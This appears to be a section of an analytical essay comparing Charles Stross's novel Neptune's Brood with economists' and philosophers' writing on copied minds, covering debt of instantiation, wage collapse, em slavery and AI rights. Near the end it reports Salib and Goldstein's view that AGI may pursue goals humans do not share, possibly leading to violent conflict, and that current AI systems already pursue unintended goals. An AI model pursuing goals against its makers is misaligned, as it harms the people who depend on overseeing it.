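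Stoddard's objection is stronger inside the novel than outside it, because in Stross's world even that narrower ban would destroy the interstellar capital market. Slow money is backed by the debts that colonies owe for their founding. Hilliard quotes a nearly identical name for such a debt, a "debt of initiation". Most of a colony's people never signed for it, so a rule that freed everyone from obligations incurred before they were born would free them too.

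According to the other passage he singled out, any society that enforces debts must have a repressive government. Taj Beacon fits the description. Its secret police leave people alone as long as they accept capitalism and don't threaten the salaries the police get from their patrons. The station also hands out free hydrocarbon sludge as food, because that is cheaper than paying police to keep the poor quiet. But one repressive station can't show that repression is inevitable. Real countries enforce debts and also have bankruptcy laws, which let people escape debts they can't pay.

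Stoddard suspected that the doctrine leads to some kind of socialism, and noted that the society Krina most admires, the squid's, is internally communist. He gave Stross credit for not just assuming that the squid have unlimited plenty. They manage without a market because they communicate far more fully than other people do, which at least addresses the problem of deciding what to produce without prices. Such communication would not be possible for two strangers ten light years apart, who have to wait twenty years for an answer.

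## The novel compared with economists' accounts of copied minds

Krina could repay Sondra only because her work was worth more than her upkeep cost. Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that cheap copying would shrink that margin almost to nothing. His 2013 post about the novel's starships is the only known direct link between *Neptune's Brood* and the literature on copied minds, though other writers in that literature raise similar questions.

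### Copying until wages fall

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines that scientists learn to model small parts of the brain before they understand how the whole brain works. They could then run a particular person's brain as software, which he called an upload and later an em. It would have that person's skills and habits.

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her possessions, job or husband. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for its life to be worth living. She might agree even if the copy starts in debt, because a lender could advance the price of its brain and body and collect the money from its wages. This arrangement is very close to the novel's debt of instantiation, and Hanson described it nineteen years earlier. He adds in a footnote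 that the lender could be the original, as Sondra was.

A lawyer who agrees to be copied has reason to agree again as long as lawyers earn more than the least she would accept on a copy's behalf. Each copy is a new competitor, so wages fall until they reach her minimum. Most lawyers might refuse to copy themselves on such terms, but refusing would not protect them, because one willing lawyer's copies could fill the profession. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay.

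In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that once a thousand scanned people compete for jobs, and a thousand useful tweaks to their minds are available, almost all wages fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware and utilities that an em (an emulated mind) needs. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he divided the wage into the cost of running the em, its share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the same job. The training share can be tiny, since a million copies of a lawyer who cost $1 million to train would each owe a dollar.

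Employers could also avoid paying for rest. A copy that works eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per working hour as one that rests for the other sixteen, so Hanson expects most workers to be such short-lived copies.

Hanson does not think ems would be miserable. Comfortable virtual surroundings cost little compared with running a brain, and nobody in them would have to be hungry or ill. Most of the gains could go to people who own shares in the firms that lend to ems. In 1994, Hanson thought a large part of all upload wages could go towards repaying loans if the law let lenders protect themselves. Lenders might refuse to lend to anyone whose fellow copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies at once.

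### A society that copying barely changed

Stross's metahumans live in a much more familiar world. Hanson complained on Overcoming Bias that they all think at about human speed, have the personalities of young or middle-aged adults today, and fill the kinds of roles found in small firms. He wrote that "society doesn't seem much changed", even though their minds can be copied and need never die.

Krina's childhood illustrates Hanson's complaint well, though he doesn't mention it. The copies he describes start work at once, knowing everything their original knew, and he considers children a poor investment. Sondra spends years raising hers, when she could copy a trained accountant instead. She might want some variety among her staff, and Hanson accepts that a large family of copies could do worse at creative work because its members think alike. But he expects other adults could supply new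 perspectives more cheaply than children could.

Matt Hilliard makes a similar complaint in Strange Horizons, but about how the characters think and behave. They land physical bodies on planets when they could transmit their minds to the surface, and they read information from the net on a screen. When Krina cries, she reports that a reflex has set off the cleaning cycle of her ocular lubricant ducts. Hilliard thinks this is inconsistent, because someone human enough to weep would just say that she cried, while someone whose mind operates her body like a character in a video game should not weep at all.

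Hanson has less reason to object to the tears, because an em is a copy of a human brain and would cry like anyone else. The metahumans' tears are harder to justify, since their makers have been editing minds for thousands of years.

In the novel's defence, Hanson grants that familiar characters make the story easier to tell to readers today, and Hilliard sees the bland narrator, the old-fashioned treasure hunt and the regular plot summaries as parts of one strategy that leaves readers free to concentrate on the economics. This is a good defence of the tears and the screens but a poor one of leaving wages alone, because the effect of copying on wages is also economics, and a reader who can follow a payment between three stars could follow that too.

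A better reason for the familiar society may be that the plot needs starships. In *The Age of Em* the economy doubles about once a month, so money invested at home would grow roughly 4,000-fold in a year, and nobody would tie it up in a voyage lasting centuries. Hanson also expects typical ems to think a thousand times faster than humans, which would make the 440-year trip to Alpha Centauri feel like 440,000 years to anyone awake on board. He concludes that ems would have very little interest in space travel. Bryan Caplan, an economist who often argues with Hanson, finds the growth estimate "astoundingly weak" and would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. If Caplan is right about growth, copied minds and slow starships could exist in the same economy.

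### How long a copy stays in debt

A short calculation, which neither Stross nor Hanson gives, connects the novel's debt with Hanson's falling wages. Let F be the cost of creating a copy and r the yearly interest rate. Let m be the copy's yearly surplus, meaning its wage minus the cost of keeping it running. If the whole surplus goes towards the debt in a steady stream, the copy is free after T years, where

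T = −ln(1 − rF/m) / r

Suppose that a copy costs 100 and the interest rate is 5%, so that the interest starts at 5 a year.

| Yearly surplus (m) | Years until the copy is free (T) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 36 |
| 5.1 | 79 |
| 5.01 | 124 |
| 5 | never |

Sondra could keep a daughter in service longer by undervaluing her work, but competition can have the same effect even when the accounts are honest. Anyone who can make a copy for 100 and collect more than 5 a year from it earns more than the market rate of interest, so they have a reason to make another. Each new copy lowers wages a little. The copying stops when the surplus has fallen to rF, which is 5 here. The payments then cover only the interest, so the debt never shrinks, and even a copy that never ages is never freed.

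Hanson's ems do age, and after a few centuries of experience their minds become too inflexible to compete. A lender has to recover the loan before then, which keeps the surplus slightly higher than it would be if ems never aged. If a copy could work for only 40 years, the surplus would settle at about 5.8, and the copy would make its last payment on the day it retired.

Krina cleared her debt after some decades and still has a practically endless life ahead of her. Either Sondra charged her much less than she cost, which would be out of character, or something in the novel limits copying. Expensive bodies alone can't explain it, because they raise F and the surplus at which copying stops rises in proportion, so a copy could still pay only the interest on her debt.

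Hanson's 1994 essay contains a more likely explanation. He suggests that some families of copies would decide centrally how many copies to make, to keep their prices up, and that individual members would lose the freedom to copy themselves. Sondra's lineage could easily work like this. She would want few enough accountants of Krina's type to keep their work valuable, and that scarcity would also earn her daughters a surplus large enough to buy their way out.

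Governments could limit copying too, but Hanson thinks this would take strong worldwide coordination and surveillance. That would be much harder between stars, though the owners of a beacon could at least control which minds enter their own system by laser.

### Would the copies be slaves?

A slave's owner gains whatever the slave produces beyond its upkeep, which is the same surplus m. This is why Hanson told io9 that "slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence". In his view, high wages attracted slavers in the past.

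Low wages may give an investor no reason to prefer owning an em, or emulated mind, to lending to it. But a lender whose debtor can never repay collects the whole surplus every year, like an owner. The em is therefore no richer under the loan, though it keeps some control over its own life.

Hanson describes that control in *The Future of Slavery*, a 2016 post that treats power over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights. Galley slaves and plantation slaves lost nearly all of these rights. Domestic and skilled slaves often decided the details of their work, kept part of what they earned and sometimes bought their freedom. A debtor has to repay a loan but mostly chooses his own job and home. Owners could also sell the rights back to the slave or to his friends as a ransom. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex and thinks slavery hurts people's motivation to do complex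 work, so for an investor "Debt should be good enough". Krina seems to fall between the skilled slave and the debtor, because she worked off her loan in her creditor's firm.

Caplan had begun the dispute on Econlib (2016) by asking why anyone would copy ordinary people when they could copy humble workaholics who have almost no private life and never complain. Most of what Hanson infers about ems from normal human behaviour would then be wrong. In effect, Caplan finds Hanson's ems too human, much as Hilliard does Stross's metahumans.

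Caplan also rejected Hanson's argument that pain must be a poor motivator in advanced jobs because employers today hardly ever use it. He answered that free workers would quit if employers used it. Where the penalty for quitting was death, as in Stalin's Soviet Union, the authorities used pain freely, and even nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution.

In a second post that July, Caplan argued that copying would give owners more power over ems. He said the only selfish reason to treat workers better than slaves is that their employer doesn't know how much they can do. An owner of ems could find out by making a few dozen copies of one mind and giving them life-or-death reasons to excel. The owner would then threaten every other copy of that mind with horrible pain if it did worse.

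Peter McCluskey replied in a comment on the post that this works only if the tasks stay much the same for a long time. If ems run at a thousand times human speed, a human owner who checks on them once a day would leave them alone for about three of their years. A reader of Hanson's post added that if ems earn only 0.1% more than their upkeep, a guard who costs 0.1% of the upkeep uses up the entire gain from owning them. But the same reader noted that an owner could punish one em during its training and then copy the frightened em, so the cost per slave would be tiny.

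Thin margins also make small differences in output matter more. Suppose an em costs 100 a year to run and produces 105. If fear raised its output by 5%, the owner's surplus would roughly double, while a 5% fall would eliminate it. Whether ems would be slaves therefore depends on whether threats improve the kind of work they do, not just on how low wages are. For work that needs initiative, Hanson probably has the better case.

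He is less convincing about docility. He reports that neither employers today nor slave buyers in the past emphasized it much, but his list of what raised slave prices in the American South includes a guarantee that the slave would not run away. He also concedes that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every slave job.

Both predictions fit parts of Stross's world. Krina pays a debt, as Hanson would expect, but then joins her sister in a plot against their creditor, the sort of trouble Caplan thinks careful selection would prevent. The assassin without a self is closer to Caplan's ideal worker. One of Caplan's readers suggested removing ems' self-awareness while keeping their intellect, but Hanson replied in the comments that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be removed to do this. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he would regard a world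 full of enslaved ems as a great outcome for humans. Another reader objected that Caplan's plan relies on ems caring about pain, which suggests they would be conscious.

### Who should keep what a digital mind earns?

Philosophers and lawyers have asked what the makers of such minds could fairly claim. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) cite Hanson and share his worry that copying could drive wages down to what a machine needs to subsist. They suggest that if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, a society might make parents post a bond, large enough to meet the child's needs, before creating one. This reverses Sondra's arrangement, because the parent pays in advance and the child owes nothing. The bond would also tend to keep wages up, because nobody could make copies simply to collect from them.

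A reader in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, proposed a related rule under which a person and all their copies would count as one citizen, with one vote, and would have to support every member. Another reader asked when a copy that had grown different could leave. In the novel, Krina's lineage lets her leave once she has paid her debt.

In their later work, Bostrom and Shulman see a reason to give developers some protection. A copy carries its expensive training with it, and if every copy could sell that training, few people would pay to produce it. They suggest that the law may have to restrict such sales. Sondra could use a rule like this to keep her daughters' skills scarce.

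The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would give AI systems much more, including the rights to own property and make binding contracts. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do what humans do and pursue plans of their own. Salib and Goldstein expect such systems to have goals that humans don't share, and fear a violent conflict. They argue that if AIs had these rights, both sides would have more to gain from trade than from fighting. A reader of the forum post with the same title asked whether AIs would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein have elsewhere proposed taxing and redistributing large fortunes, whoever holds them.

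Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for AI rights. Companies own their AI systems, so an AGI would have no right to refuse work or keep what it earned, and would have little reason to make an effort. The paper compares this with serfdom in Russia, whose abolition raised total output by nearly 18%, according to one study. It also stresses that unfree labour was often immensely profitable for owners, while everyone else became poorer. Hanson's claim is about a market in which competition has already removed the surplus, so it is consistent with the possibility that owners could make large profits before then.

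The comparison with serfs assumes that an AGI would want something it could buy. Salib and Goldstein think it would, because current AI systems already pursue goals their makers did not intend. Caplan's perfectly docile worker would want nothing, so paying it would not make it work harder.

They also suggest that AI companies could receive a share of their creations' earnings. In the example above, where a copy costs 100 and has a surplus of 10 a year, receiving half the surplus forever is worth as much to the maker as full repayment over fourteen years. The copy would keep some of its surplus from the first day, but it would never finish paying.

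A legal limit on the makers' share could also protect wages. If makers could take no more than half, they would stop producing copies once the surplus fell to 10, because half of 10 just covers the interest on 100. Each copy would keep the other 5. The limit would fail if people made copies for love or company instead of profit. Businesspeople might also evade it by secretly running copies of themselves, as Hanson expects them to do under a minimum wage.

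*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) is more pessimistic about what an AI could keep. It imagines a company called Parent whose AI, Orphan, goes into business for itself. Parent would certainly want the profits, and might have programmed Orphan to hand them over. Even if the law changed to let Orphan run a company without a human owner, Parent could still claim any income that depended on its patents. Krina was better off in one respect, because she owed a definite sum and her work reduced it. Parent's claim would not shrink as Orphan worked, although patents expire, usually after twenty years.

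Some proposals go as far as full self-ownership, which Krina calls being an autonome. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests giving AIs that ask for it both self-ownership and the right to make contracts. A commenter on *AI welfare vs. AI rights* thought economic rights were the wrong priority, because a right not to be tortured matters far more than a right to start a business. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay inspired by *The Age of Em*, has the same fear about a world where whoever owns a server may run anyone on it. But the two kinds of right support each other. Property is of little use to a worker whose employer can hurt it until it hands the property over, which is why Salib and Goldstein include protection from such harm among their basic rights.

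Hanson also opposes keeping digital minds in service to humans, which he says "looks a lot like slavery to me" in a later post, *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*. He would let them compete freely, and he welcomes the pressure of living near subsistence because he thinks it would keep their cultures healthy. This would free them from owners, but the competition could leave many unable to pay off their lenders. In his 1994 essay, a copy that runs out of money faces eviction from its own brain and body.
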